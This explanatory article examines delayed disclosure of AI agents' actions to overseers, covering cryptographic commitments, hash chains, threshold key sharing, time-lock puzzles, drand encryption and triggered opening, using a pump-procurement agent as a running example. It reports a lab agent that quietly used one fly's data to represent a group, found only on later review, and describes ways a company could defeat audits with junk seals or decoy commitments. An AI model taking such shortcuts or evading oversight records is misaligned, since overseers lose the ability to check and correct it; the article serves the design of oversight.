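# Delayed disclosure of AI agent actions to overseers

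## What it means to lock in an action before showing it to an overseer

Delayed disclosure records what an AI agent does so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, but lets the agent's overseers read it only after a set time or once some condition holds. Suppose a manufacturer authorizes an AI agent to spend up to $50,000 on 200 pumps that a rival also wants. The agent bids $44,000, then $48,000, then, through some error, $56,000, which the supplier accepts. With each bid, the manufacturer's software sends an outside auditor a short code that fixes the bid's content without revealing it. The auditor, which has other clients in the trade, can read the bids only after the deal closes. The delay keeps the auditor from leaking the bids in time to help the rival, but it also means the auditor learns of the $6,000 overspend too late to prevent it.

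The pumps are invented, but companies already delegate this sort of work. PYMNTS's trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals for large corporations, while the rules for governing them lag behind. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better documented case, though a small and friendly one. For a week, 69 Anthropic employees let agents haggle over their belongings, each with a $100 budget. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and nobody could step in once trading began. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic added in a footnote that it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

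### The terms

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. An overseer is whoever is responsible for checking what the agent does. This could be its user, the company running it, an auditor or a regulator, and a trusted program can do some of the checking. One purchase may have several overseers. The purchasing manager might read every bid immediately while the auditor has to wait, so the disclosure delay (the time between an action and when an overseer can read it) is defined separately for each overseer.

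The short code that the auditor receives is a commitment. Like a sealed envelope, it hides its contents from the auditor and prevents the company from changing them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an algorithm takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns a commitment, com ← Commit(m; ρ). The commitment must be hiding, so that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, so that no feasible computation can open the same com to two different messages. A common way to build a commitment is with a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint. In the auction protocol for AI agents in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), each bid carries such a fingerprint. Only the auctioneer sees the bid before the close, and the bidder later reveals the amount and the random value, which must match the fingerprint.

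Unlike a sealed envelope, a commitment does not contain the message, so somebody has to keep the message and hand it over at the opening, when the overseer reads it and checks it against the code. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes it, the commitment guarantees only that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and that any later change would show. A record can therefore be false even if it was committed promptly.

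Other writers use "commit" in senses unrelated to sealing a record. *PROVISO* (2026), a method for securing agents, uses it to mean passing an action to the program that executes it. Chan and colleagues discuss "commitment devices", which are enforced promises, such as money in escrow.

Real-time monitoring means checking actions before or while they take effect, early enough to stop them. It doesn't have to leave a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a filter that deletes harmful text messages immediately, which is separate from keeping the chat logs. After-the-fact review means checking actions once they have taken effect. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls this post-hoc auditing and gives an example from fieldwork in a biology laboratory. An agent that had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light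 on and off used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By luck, its answer still fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

### Five events and three orders

Every scheme for delayed disclosure arranges the same five events: the action becomes fixed, so that nobody can change it unnoticed; it takes effect; an overseer gains access to it; the overseer reviews it; and someone intervenes by blocking the action, reversing it or limiting the damage.

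Let e be the time at which the action takes effect, and let d, r and i be the times of disclosure, review and intervention. An intervention prevents the action only if i comes before e. An overseer cannot object to a bid on its merits before reviewing it, or review it before gaining access, so d ≤ r ≤ i. Prevention therefore requires d < e. If disclosure comes after the effect, even a diligent auditor cannot prevent the action. A spending cap in the payment software could still block the $56,000 bid, but then the software is acting as an overseer with no delay. The condition does not depend on when the action was fixed, because a seal protects the record but does not stop the purchase.

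| Order | What happens to the $56,000 bid | Can the auditor stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose before effect | The auditor reads the bid, then the supplier receives it | Yes, and can press for a different bid |
| Fix, take effect, disclose later | The software seals the bid, the supplier accepts it, the auditor reads it | No, only seek to undo or correct it |
| Fix, disclose, wait, take effect | The software seals the bid, the auditor reads it, a waiting period runs, the supplier receives it | Yes, until the wait ends |

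Disclosing an action before it takes effect puts the check at what *PROVISO* calls the commitment point, after the model has proposed the action and before a program runs it. The check happens there because some effects, such as data sent outside the company, cannot be withdrawn. The drawback is that when the action is a bid, the auditor knows it while a rival would still pay to know it, and can steer the bidding.

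If a sealed record opens only after the agent has acted, the overseer can undo the action only if it is still reversible. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, classes starting a financial transaction as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages. Contracts can make some transactions reversible for a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, with the caveat that they work "only at human speed". If the pump contract allows seven days for cancellation, the company can still get its money back when the auditor can read the bids on day two, but probably not when they open on day nine. The length of a delay should therefore be judged against the last moment at which somebody can undo the action. A late opening can also prevent later mistakes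 of the same kind, since an auditor who reads Monday's purchase on Tuesday can suspend the agent before it makes Wednesday's.

The remaining order produces a held action, which is final in content but has not yet taken effect. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a similar protocol, with software in the overseer's place. Trusted software seals the proposed operation and then validates it, and the operation can take effect only if validation succeeds. The identifier of a sealed operation stays bound to its content even if the system aborts the operation, so nobody can reuse it for different content. An auditor in this position can refuse the $56,000 bid but cannot quietly rewrite it. However, holding each action slows a live negotiation. In the simulated procurement bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models reached agreement 99.4% of the time when the seller opened,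 after about three rounds on average. A half-hour hold on every bid could stretch such an exchange over an afternoon, and the rival might buy the pumps in the meantime.

Early disclosure does not guarantee control either. Anthropic ran four versions of its market in parallel. In two of them, including the one whose deals counted, staff could read offers on the company's messaging system as the agents made them, but could not stop them.

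### Two meanings of "threshold"

In cryptography, threshold opening means that a record can be opened only by at least k of its n key-holders acting together. The manufacturer, for example, could divide the key to its bid records among five people so that any three can open them together but no two can. Requiring more than one party does not by itself make a scheme a threshold scheme. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system, still in internal testing, for tracing an agent to the person behind it. A legal authority must compel one agency to give up a reference and then compel another to turn that reference into an identity. According to the paper, this is not a threshold scheme, because the two disclosures are separate and sequential.

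In monitoring, a threshold is a level of suspicion. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest raising a flag when an indicator passes a set level, such as when a transaction exceeds a certain amount or price movements across many agents look like collusion. A record that becomes readable at that point has a triggered opening. If the record is sealed, detecting the trigger usually requires a program with access to bids that the auditor cannot yet read.

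One design can combine a suspicion level with a group of key-holders. For example, a bid over $50,000 might alert five key-holders, three of whom must then agree to open the record. The suspicion level determines when they consider opening it, and requiring three to agree guards against one curious or corrupt person opening it alone.

### Delay by design and delay by neglect

Much oversight happens late without anyone planning it, unlike a designed delay, whose end point someone chose in advance for a reason. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their coding agents at work, though they could have. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and many relied on the finished output. The study's hypothesis is that they delegated small, quick tasks that hardly seemed worth watching. The volume of agent output can also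 slow an overseer down. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages over a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words.

In the notation above, a designed delay makes d later, while neglect leaves d early but lets r slip later. The manufacturer loses the same $6,000 either way, but the remedies differ. A shorter delay doesn't help an auditor who has the records but no time to read them, and better alarms don't help an auditor who has no access to the records.

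People may also never detect a problem. In the two Anthropic markets that mixed a stronger and a weaker model, people with the weaker one got worse prices. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another. With the results in front of them, participants still rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and 11 of the 28 who had a different model in each mixed run preferred what the weaker one had got them.

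Sealing an agent's records weakens oversight when a program would otherwise have been watching, because a program can check each bid as the agent makes it. The delay makes little difference for the developers with small tasks, since nobody would have been watching the agent anyway.

### Four views

There is no established literature on delaying the disclosure of AI agents' actions to their overseers, and no large AI deployment is known to work this way. The closest work seals records for other purposes. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes locking in AI judges' verdicts before revealing which model they judged, based on a pilot with a few questions. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent calls issue signed, encrypted receipts for its actions, which the agent's owner can decrypt. Neither paper examines what happens when the people who might have to stop an agent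 see its actions only after a delay. The four views on that question come from different fields, and their proponents mostly do not respond to one another.

People who favour delay for confidentiality argue that an overseer needs a true record but can wait for it until its contents can no longer do damage. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs the buyer never to reveal the highest price it would accept, but a careless audit log could reveal it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) illustrates the general problem with an agent that sends an email. An auditor may need to check the email months later, so a naive system copies the recipient, subject and body into a permanent log. If the system redacts the sensitive parts as it writes the log, the auditor cannot tell what is missing. The paper's solution is to minimise which fields each part of the system sees,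 and it does not involve delay. Another solution would be to seal the full record until the secret is no longer sensitive. This suits a bid much better than a medical file, which may stay sensitive for a lifetime.

The argument from independence comes from the economics of human experts. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) separates information about the consequences of an agent's action from information about the action itself. The agent in its model is an expert concerned about their career. According to the abstract, if the employer can see the action, the expert has reason to ignore useful private knowledge and do what people expect of an able expert. This worsens both the decision and the employer's ability to judge talent. An earlier version, from 2004, identifies the condition under which an employer gains by committing not to observe the action. By analogy, an AI agent might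 drop a good but unusual bid because it would look odd to the auditor. But it is far from clear that AI agents have anything like career concerns, and the pressure to conform may survive the delay because the auditor still reads the bids a week later.

One argument against any delay is that oversight has to happen while the agent acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs misses too many errors, and that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, says meaningful human oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Partnership on AI would give much of the monitoring to automated systems that flag anomalies and then halt the agent or call a person, though it concedes that this can cost about as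 much as deploying the agents. In the opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar, a contributor to the Partnership on AI report, adds that limits set in advance only work for failures somebody foresaw.

The remaining view is that neither a uniform delay nor constant monitoring makes sense. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring during the action defeats the autonomy people deploy agents for, while looser monitoring misses failures that build up over many steps. One response is to hold back only the most important actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks for intervention before irreversible actions, and for software that suspends only the steps that depend on a held action. The pump agent could then keep comparing freight quotes while its bid waits. Another response is to give each overseer a different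 delay. For example, a program could see every bid immediately, the purchasing manager within the hour, and the auditor after the close. Chan and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal to limit each party's access to the minimum it needs, but they vary the detail and number of records a party may see, not the timing.

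## How a record is sealed and how it is opened later

When the pump agent bids $48,000, the manufacturer's software draws a long random number r, joins it to the text of the bid m, and computes

C = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The result is 256 bits long, however long the bid is. The auditor receives C and notes when it arrived. At the opening, the company hands over m and r, and the auditor checks that they hash to C.

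The commitment is binding as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. To pass off the $56,000 bid as a $49,000 one, the company would need a second random value r′ such that H($49,000, r′) = H($56,000, r). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which describes a method for checking that a company hasn't picked flattering samples from a dataset, lists the collision resistance of SHA-256 as its first assumption. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant, but people have confidence in it because years of attempts to break it have failed.

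The commitment hides the agent's action only if the hash includes an r that the auditor can't guess. Suppose an agent bids in whole dollars up to $50,000 and its software sends the auditor a hash of the bid alone. The auditor can hash every possible bid and compare the results, which takes at most 50,000 guesses and a fraction of a second on a laptop. If the hash also includes a random 256-bit r, the auditor has to guess r as well, and there are 2^256 possibilities for every bid. Chainlink's *Commitment Scheme*, a reference page from a blockchain company, adds that a predictable random number generator can make the commitment guessable again. The software also needs a new r for each bid. If it reuses one, equal bids produce equal commitments, and opening the first bid reveals the r used for the rest.

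Some commitments allow arithmetic under the seal. A Pedersen commitment has the form C = g^m h^r, where g and h are fixed public elements of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

g^m₁ h^r₁ × g^m₂ h^r₂ = g^(m₁+m₂) h^(r₁+r₂)

If the agent bought pumps from three suppliers, the company could reveal the total price and the total of the three random values. The auditor could then check the total price against the $50,000 limit without learning any single price. However, a company with a large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms and open such a commitment to any amount.

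### Linking many commitments

An auditor with separate commitments cannot easily tell whether they are in the right order or whether one is missing. A hash chain fixes the order by hashing each new commitment together with the previous link, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Cᵢ), so a change to the fifth entry alters every link from that point on. An auditor who holds the fiftieth link can detect a change to any of the first fifty entries. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence of what AI agents did, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The chain only works if somebody outside the company holds a recent link, because a company that keeps the whole chain private can alter an entry and recompute everything after it.

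Chains are slow to check. To prove that the fifth of a million entries belongs to a chain, the company has to supply nearly all the later ones, so that the auditor can recompute the links up to the latest. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on up to a single hash, the root. With four entries the root is

H( H(C₁, C₂), H(C₃, C₄) )

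and to prove that C₃ is in the tree, the company supplies C₄ and H(C₁, C₂). The auditor hashes C₃ with C₄, hashes the result with H(C₁, C₂), and compares the outcome with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, twenty hashes prove membership among 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach found similarly small proofs that a newer version of a log extends an older one. An outsider can therefore check that the log is append-only, and the public logs of web certificates work this way. A tree also lets the company open one bid and leave its neighbours sealed, because the auditor sees only their hashes. However, a person who controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will catch, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes of his own system.

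### The company opens the record itself

In the simplest opening, described above, the company reveals m and r. It can do so at any moment, which is convenient in an emergency, but it can also refuse. Binding prevents the company from lying about the bid, but nothing in the mathematics forces the company to reveal it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* assumes that the committing party may withhold anything it has not yet published.

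The same paper assumes that this party may register many commitments under many keys, so the manufacturer could commit to both a real bid of $56,000 and a fictitious one of $49,000, and later open only the second. Requiring a single numbered chain of commitments is a fair defence, because the auditor can ask for every entry. A contract can also treat failure to open an entry as a breach. But the auditor still can't tell whether someone is hiding an overspend or has accidentally lost the random number needed to open the entry.

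To take the decision away from the company, its software can encrypt m and r with a key K and give the auditor the encrypted record along with C. The auditor then needs only K to read the record. The remaining methods differ in where K comes from.

An encrypted record, unlike a hash, grows with its contents. This is a small problem, because a rival might guess from an unusually long record that the agent had made a complicated offer. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), a voting proposal that seals each policy until a set time, deals with this by padding every policy to the same size before encrypting it.

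### A trustee with a clock

The company can give K to a trustee, such as a notary, with instructions to release it at noon on Friday. Timothy May suggested something like this on a mailing list in 1993. The trustee can open the record early, whether out of good sense, for a bribe or under a court order. The trustee can also lose K, which would prevent the opening.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, worked out a version in which the trustee doesn't have to store anything for its customers. Its main job is to publish a new secret at regular intervals, say every hour. The company sends K and a future time, and the trustee returns K encrypted under the secret it will publish at that time. The secrets satisfy

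s(t−1) = f(s(t))

where f is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone who has Friday's secret can therefore work back to Thursday's, but nobody can work forward from Thursday's to Friday's. An auditor who was away for a week needs only the latest secret.

In a variant, the trustee first publishes a public key for every future date, then releases each matching private key when its date arrives. The company can then seal a record without contacting the trustee. At 200 bytes a key, one key for each day of the next fifty years takes up about 3.6 megabytes. Rivest and colleagues thought a trustee this simple would fit inside a small tamper-proof device.

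In an emergency, a trustee of this kind can't open one customer's records early without also opening other customers' records. If it publishes Friday's secret on Wednesday to expose the pump agent's bids, it also opens every record that any other customer had sealed for Friday or earlier, because each secret yields all the earlier ones.

The sealed record may also contain nothing worth reading. Rivest and colleagues point out that, until the secrets are released, an observer can't check that the published material is a proper encryption of anything in particular. A company could therefore seal junk, which would in effect be refusing to open its record, and the auditor would find out only on the day set for opening it. Rivest and colleagues add that a company could in principle prove certain facts about a message without revealing it, though with difficulty.

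### Several key-holders

Dividing the key K among several people avoids relying on any one of them. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The company picks a random slope, here 3, and so gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11. The secret is the value at x = 0. Each of three people receives the value at another point:

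- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13 mod 11 = 2
- f(3) = 16 mod 11 = 5

Any two of them can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. The holders of 10 and 2 subtract to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from 10, the value at x = 1, to get 7. The holders of 2 and 5 find the same slope and subtract it twice from 2, the value at x = 2, to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The values 10 and 5 are two steps apart and differ by −5, or 6 modulo 11, so their holders also find a slope of 6 / 2 = 3 and the secret 7.

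One share on its own reveals nothing about the secret. The person with 10 knows that the line passes through (1, 10), but exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and the company chose the slope at random, so the share doesn't favour any of them. Unlike the protection from a hash or a puzzle, this holds however much computing power the person has. Real systems replace 11 with a prime hundreds of bits long.

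Requiring k people instead of two takes a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a quadratic would let any three of five people open the pump records. Three corrupt holders could then open the records early, and three who refuse could keep them shut, because the other two would be too few. In general, with n holders, any k can open the records and any n − k + 1 can block the opening. Requiring four of five makes an early leak less likely but lets two people block the opening, so the manufacturer has to decide which risk concerns it more.

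Cryptographers state the secrecy requirement as a game, and *Resilient Liquid Democracy* gives a version for sealed records. An attacker picks two messages. A referee flips a coin to choose one, seals it until a set time, and gives the sealed message to the attacker. The attacker may also take the shares of up to k − 1 committee members. The scheme is secure if, before the set time, no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which message was sealed.

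The definition does not specify how long the committee keeps the same key. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) studies committees that decrypt pending blockchain transactions. If the committee uses one long-lived key, a leak in one period also exposes every later period. With a new key each period, the leak exposes only that period, even if the committee's members stay the same. Much the same applies to the pump records. If one key protects a year of bids, three holders who assemble it to examine one suspicious bid can then read all the others. A separate key for each deal limits what they, or a thief, can read.

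### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner also looked for a delay that needs no trustee. They rejected encrypting the record with a key short enough to guess in about a week, because a thousand computers can divide the guessing and finish a thousand times sooner. The week is also only an average, since a lucky guesser may find the key at once.

"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" describes a puzzle that takes a long series of squarings to solve. The paper compares solving it to having a baby, which two women can't do in four and a half months. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers hardly help.

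1. It multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, and computes φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
2. It estimates how many squarings modulo n the solver's machine can do per second, S, and for a delay of T seconds sets t = TS.
3. It encrypts the record with a random key K, picks a random number a, and hides K by computing C_K = K + a^(2^t) mod n.
4. It publishes n, a, t, C_K and the encrypted record, and erases p and q.

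The solver starts with a and squares t times to get a^(2^t), then subtracts this from C_K to find K. The company knew φ(n), so it could skip the t squarings by reducing the exponent 2^t to e = 2^t mod φ(n) and computing a^e.

The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) has an example small enough to follow by hand, with n = 253, a = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The company knows that 253 = 11 × 23, so φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. It reduces 2^10 = 1,024 modulo 220 to 144 and finds that 2^144 mod 253 is also 71. The shortcut saves almost no work here, but with 80 trillion squarings and a 2,048-bit modulus, the company needs only a few thousand steps, while everyone else has to do all 80 trillion.

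Somebody has to work on the puzzle continuously to open it, whereas a trustee can release a record on a set date. If the auditor starts a ten-year puzzle five years late, it opens about five years late. Rivest and colleagues thought the method worked best for delays of less than a month, and preferred trustees wherever the timing had to be exact.

Rivest nevertheless tried a much longer delay. In 1999 he set a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and meant it to last another 35 years. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Rivest explained how he chose that number in his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. Computers in 1999 managed about 3,000 squarings a second in Java. He assumed that they would get 22% faster every year until 2012 and 7.5% faster every year after that, making them about 65 times faster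 overall. At the 1999 speed the puzzle would have taken some 840 years, so the 35-year target depended almost entirely on this forecast.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) puts the computation at three years and three months. Fabrot ran it on one core of a home desktop, at a rate that works out to more than 700,000 squarings a second, about 250 times Rivest's starting figure. Part of the gain came from replacing the Java program with a faster arithmetic library. A second team finished within weeks of him after computing for only two months on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure for a single task. In *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, a Wired article, Rivest admitted that he had overestimated the difficulty and hadn't foreseen such chips.

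The puzzle lasted twenty years instead of thirty-five, which is within a factor of two, as Rivest said in the talk. But this overstates how well the method worked, because Fabrot only came across the puzzle in 2015. At Rivest's growth rates, someone who began then would have needed about two decades, but Fabrot needed little more than three years. The puzzle went unsolved for as long as it did partly because few people were trying to solve it. Rivest has set a new one, which should take at least 15 years according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

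The pump bids need a delay of only days, so the manufacturer could measure today's machines instead of forecasting the speed of future ones. It would still have to account for differences in speed between machines. The Register reported that the specialized chip ran about ten times faster than the software approach, so a puzzle that takes the auditor's desktop a week might take a well-equipped rival 17 hours.

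### Encryption to a future date

A newer method goes back to trustees but spreads the trust over many organisations and requires almost nothing of them. The League of Entropy is a group of companies, universities and foundations that jointly run drand, a public randomness service. At fixed intervals, called rounds, the service publishes a number that nobody could have predicted. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, showed that this number can serve as a decryption key, so a company can lock a record today and the key to open it will not exist until a later round.

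The construction works like this, leaving out the checks against tampering.

1. The members hold shares of a secret number s that none of them knows in full. Everyone knows the public key P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve.
2. Each round number corresponds to a known time, and anyone can turn it into a point Q on a related curve. When the time comes, enough members together compute and publish the round's value, π = sQ.
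3. To seal K for that round, the company picks a random number u, publishes uG, and masks K with e(P, Q)^u. Here e is a pairing, a function with the property that e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab).
4. Once π is public, anyone can compute e(uG, π) and remove the mask.

The last step works because both expressions equal e(G, Q)^(su). The company computes this value from u and the public key, and the auditor computes it from uG and the published value π. Before the round, an outsider has neither u nor π.

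The service never handles the company's records, and its work does not increase with their number. Gailly and colleagues note that once the round arrives, even the person who encrypted a message cannot prevent others from decrypting it. An auditor that already has the encrypted record can therefore open it without the company's cooperation, which a plain commitment does not allow.

The rival can also remove the time-lock once the round arrives. If the bids should stay confidential after the deal closes, the company has to encrypt them with the auditor's public key before adding the time-lock. When the round arrives, the auditor removes the time-lock and then decrypts the bids with its private key.

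This method has the same limits as any threshold scheme, on a larger scale. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, a threshold of malicious nodes could generate all future values and so open every record at once. The current network started with 18 organisations running 22 nodes. The threshold must exceed half the nodes, so at least 12 nodes, run by at least eight organisations, would have had to collude. drand's *Security Model* recommends replacing the members' shares often, which makes old shares useless to a thief. But the underlying secret stays the same, so a thief who collects enough shares between two replacements can still compute every later value.

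An attacker who takes enough nodes offline delays every opening for as long as the attack lasts. If the service shut down permanently, the members would delete their keys and nobody could open the records still sealed, at least until quantum computers can break the encryption. Gailly and colleagues reported that the service had run without interruption since 2020, and the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page has shown 100% uptime over 90 days.

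A fixed date also causes problems when the business schedule changes. Suppose the company seals its bids until Friday noon, when the sale is due to close, and the supplier then extends the sale to Tuesday. The bids still become readable on Friday. If the company used the extra layer, only the auditor can read them, but the delay was supposed to keep the auditor out until the sale closed.

### Opening on suspicion

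A trigger opens a record when specified events occur, instead of on a set date. The most developed design comes from a system Apple announced in August 2021 to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos its customers uploaded to iCloud, while learning nothing about their other photos.

According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, the phone would upload each photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet of information about it. The voucher had two layers. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer only if the photo matched an entry in a database of known images. Removing it released one share of the account's secret key, which was divided by Shamir's method. With enough shares, the servers could rebuild the key and read the inner layer of the matching vouchers, which a person would then review. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and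 Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) gave the initial threshold as 30 matches, and ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quoted the same figure from Apple's security review.

Below the threshold, the servers could not open any of the records. The cryptographer Benny Pinkas confirmed in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, that this included records of photos that really did match. The phone would also add dummy matches so that the servers could not count the real ones. In *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, Open Privacy complained that Apple never said how the phone would choose the dummies or how much uncertainty they created.

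The design shows that a triggered opening doesn't always need a program that can read the sealed records. An agent's software could produce a voucher for every payment and release a share whenever the recipient was on a list of suspected fraudsters. The auditor would learn nothing about ordinary payments. But the method only compares items with a list, so it could not detect a foolish bid or a new kind of misbehavior by the agent.

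The threshold is also hard to choose. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by mistake, independently of the others. If one match opens the record, the auditor will be able to read this harmless record 63% of the time. If five matches are needed, this falls to about 0.4%, but a misbehaving agent may take four bad actions before anyone can read the record. Apple could accept such a delay because it was looking for collections of images. An agent that can do serious harm with a single payment needs a threshold of one, or some other method.

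Much also depends on who writes the list. Critics of Apple's plan worried that governments would press the company to search for other things. ITPro reported that Apple responded by saying it would flag only images supplied by clearing houses in more than one country. Apple kept the right to change the threshold, but Open Privacy quotes its promise never to go below the level at which it would wrongly flag one account in a trillion. The encryption guaranteed neither safeguard, because it enforced whatever list and threshold Apple chose. The blog post *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* records that Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and later dropped it. Its cryptography was therefore never tested by use at scale.

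### Opening early in an emergency

In the pump example, the records open on day nine, two days after the right to cancel runs out. Suppose someone in the accounts department notices on day two that too much money has left the bank. To get the records opened early, the auditor can call the trustee if a trustee holds the key, but has to persuade three keyholders if five people share it.

Time-lock puzzles, encryption to a future drand round and triggered opening stop a corrupt insider from opening a record early, but they can also block an honest insider who needs to. With a time-lock puzzle, nobody can open the record on request, so the auditor can only try to solve the puzzle sooner with a faster computer. With drand, the members would have to publish a value early that also opens every other record in the world sealed for that round, and they have no reason to do so over a question about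 pumps. Triggered opening fails if the overspend was not on the list of triggers.

If the company still has its own copy of the bids, it can show that copy to the auditor on day two and use C to prove that it is genuine. This helps when the company is as alarmed as the auditor, but not if the company has erased its copy or is itself under suspicion.

Combining methods can restore the option of opening a record early in an emergency. The software can seal K twice, once for a drand round on day nine and once for any three of the five key-holders. The record then opens on day nine even if all five have disappeared, and earlier if three of them agree. However, three dishonest holders can leak it. If the software instead seals K with one method and then seals the result with the other, opening the record early requires both corrupt key-holders and a broken drand network, but either the key-holders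 or the network can keep it closed permanently.

The table leaves aside any copy of the record that the company keeps for itself.

| Method | Who can open early | Who can block the opening | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reveals m and r | The company | The company, by refusing or by losing r | The company, to cooperate |
| Trustee with a clock | The trustee | The trustee | The trustee, to be honest, punctual and secure |
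| Threshold opening, k of n | Any k key-holders together | Any n − k + 1 key-holders | Enough key-holders that fewer than k are corrupt and at least k remain available |
| Time-lock puzzle | Nobody on request, though faster hardware shortens the wait | Nobody, but it stays shut if no one does the computing | The company, to build a valid puzzle, erase p and q, and estimate the solver's speed correctly |
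| Encryption to a future drand round | A threshold of nodes, which could then open everyone's records | Enough nodes going offline, or a shutdown of the network | The network's operators, to stay honest and keep running |
| Triggered opening, as in Apple's design | Whoever controls the list or the threshold | The software that makes the vouchers, by producing faulty ones | The authors of the list, and the software on the agent's side |

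## The case for delay to protect confidential information

Some overseers have a right to know what an agent did, but telling them immediately would do harm. The pump agent's auditor could leak a bid to the rival. An agent that emails patients for a hospital would expose medical details to everyone who can read its log. An agent investigating a fraud would fail if the suspect could read its record during the investigation, even though the suspect may be entitled to see it eventually. A commitment lets these overseers get an account later that they can trust, without relying on anyone's honesty in the meantime.

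People who hold this view also argue that delayed disclosure should be compared with no disclosure, and not only with live monitoring, which makes it look worse. An organisation that has to choose between exposing a secret and saying nothing will often say nothing, and a sealed record that overseers can read later is better than that.

### Sealed surveillance orders

US law enforcement agencies can obtain a person's emails from a technology company with a federal judge's order under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. In 2016 these agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts, and many of these requests were backed by court orders. Judges often seal the orders and forbid the company to tell its customer, because a suspect who knew would change their behaviour.

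*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) describes the harms of the secrecy, drawing on the work of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge. Courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Targets can't appeal against orders they have never heard of, and companies have little reason to. Outsiders can't tell how much surveillance there is. Secrecy also leaves room for abuse. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

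Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, giving such details as the kind of data and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version, in which each party posts entries to a public append-only log:

- The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires. The other cover-sheet details are optional.
- The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request fits an order to which a judge has committed.
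- The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It then posts a commitment to the data it is handing over, with a proof that the data fit the order.

When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and, once it is open, check it against the commitment. Because the expiry date is public, people can notice if a seal has been forgotten. However, the judge can still refuse, and the agency may never open its own commitments, so some information that seems only delayed could stay secret permanently.

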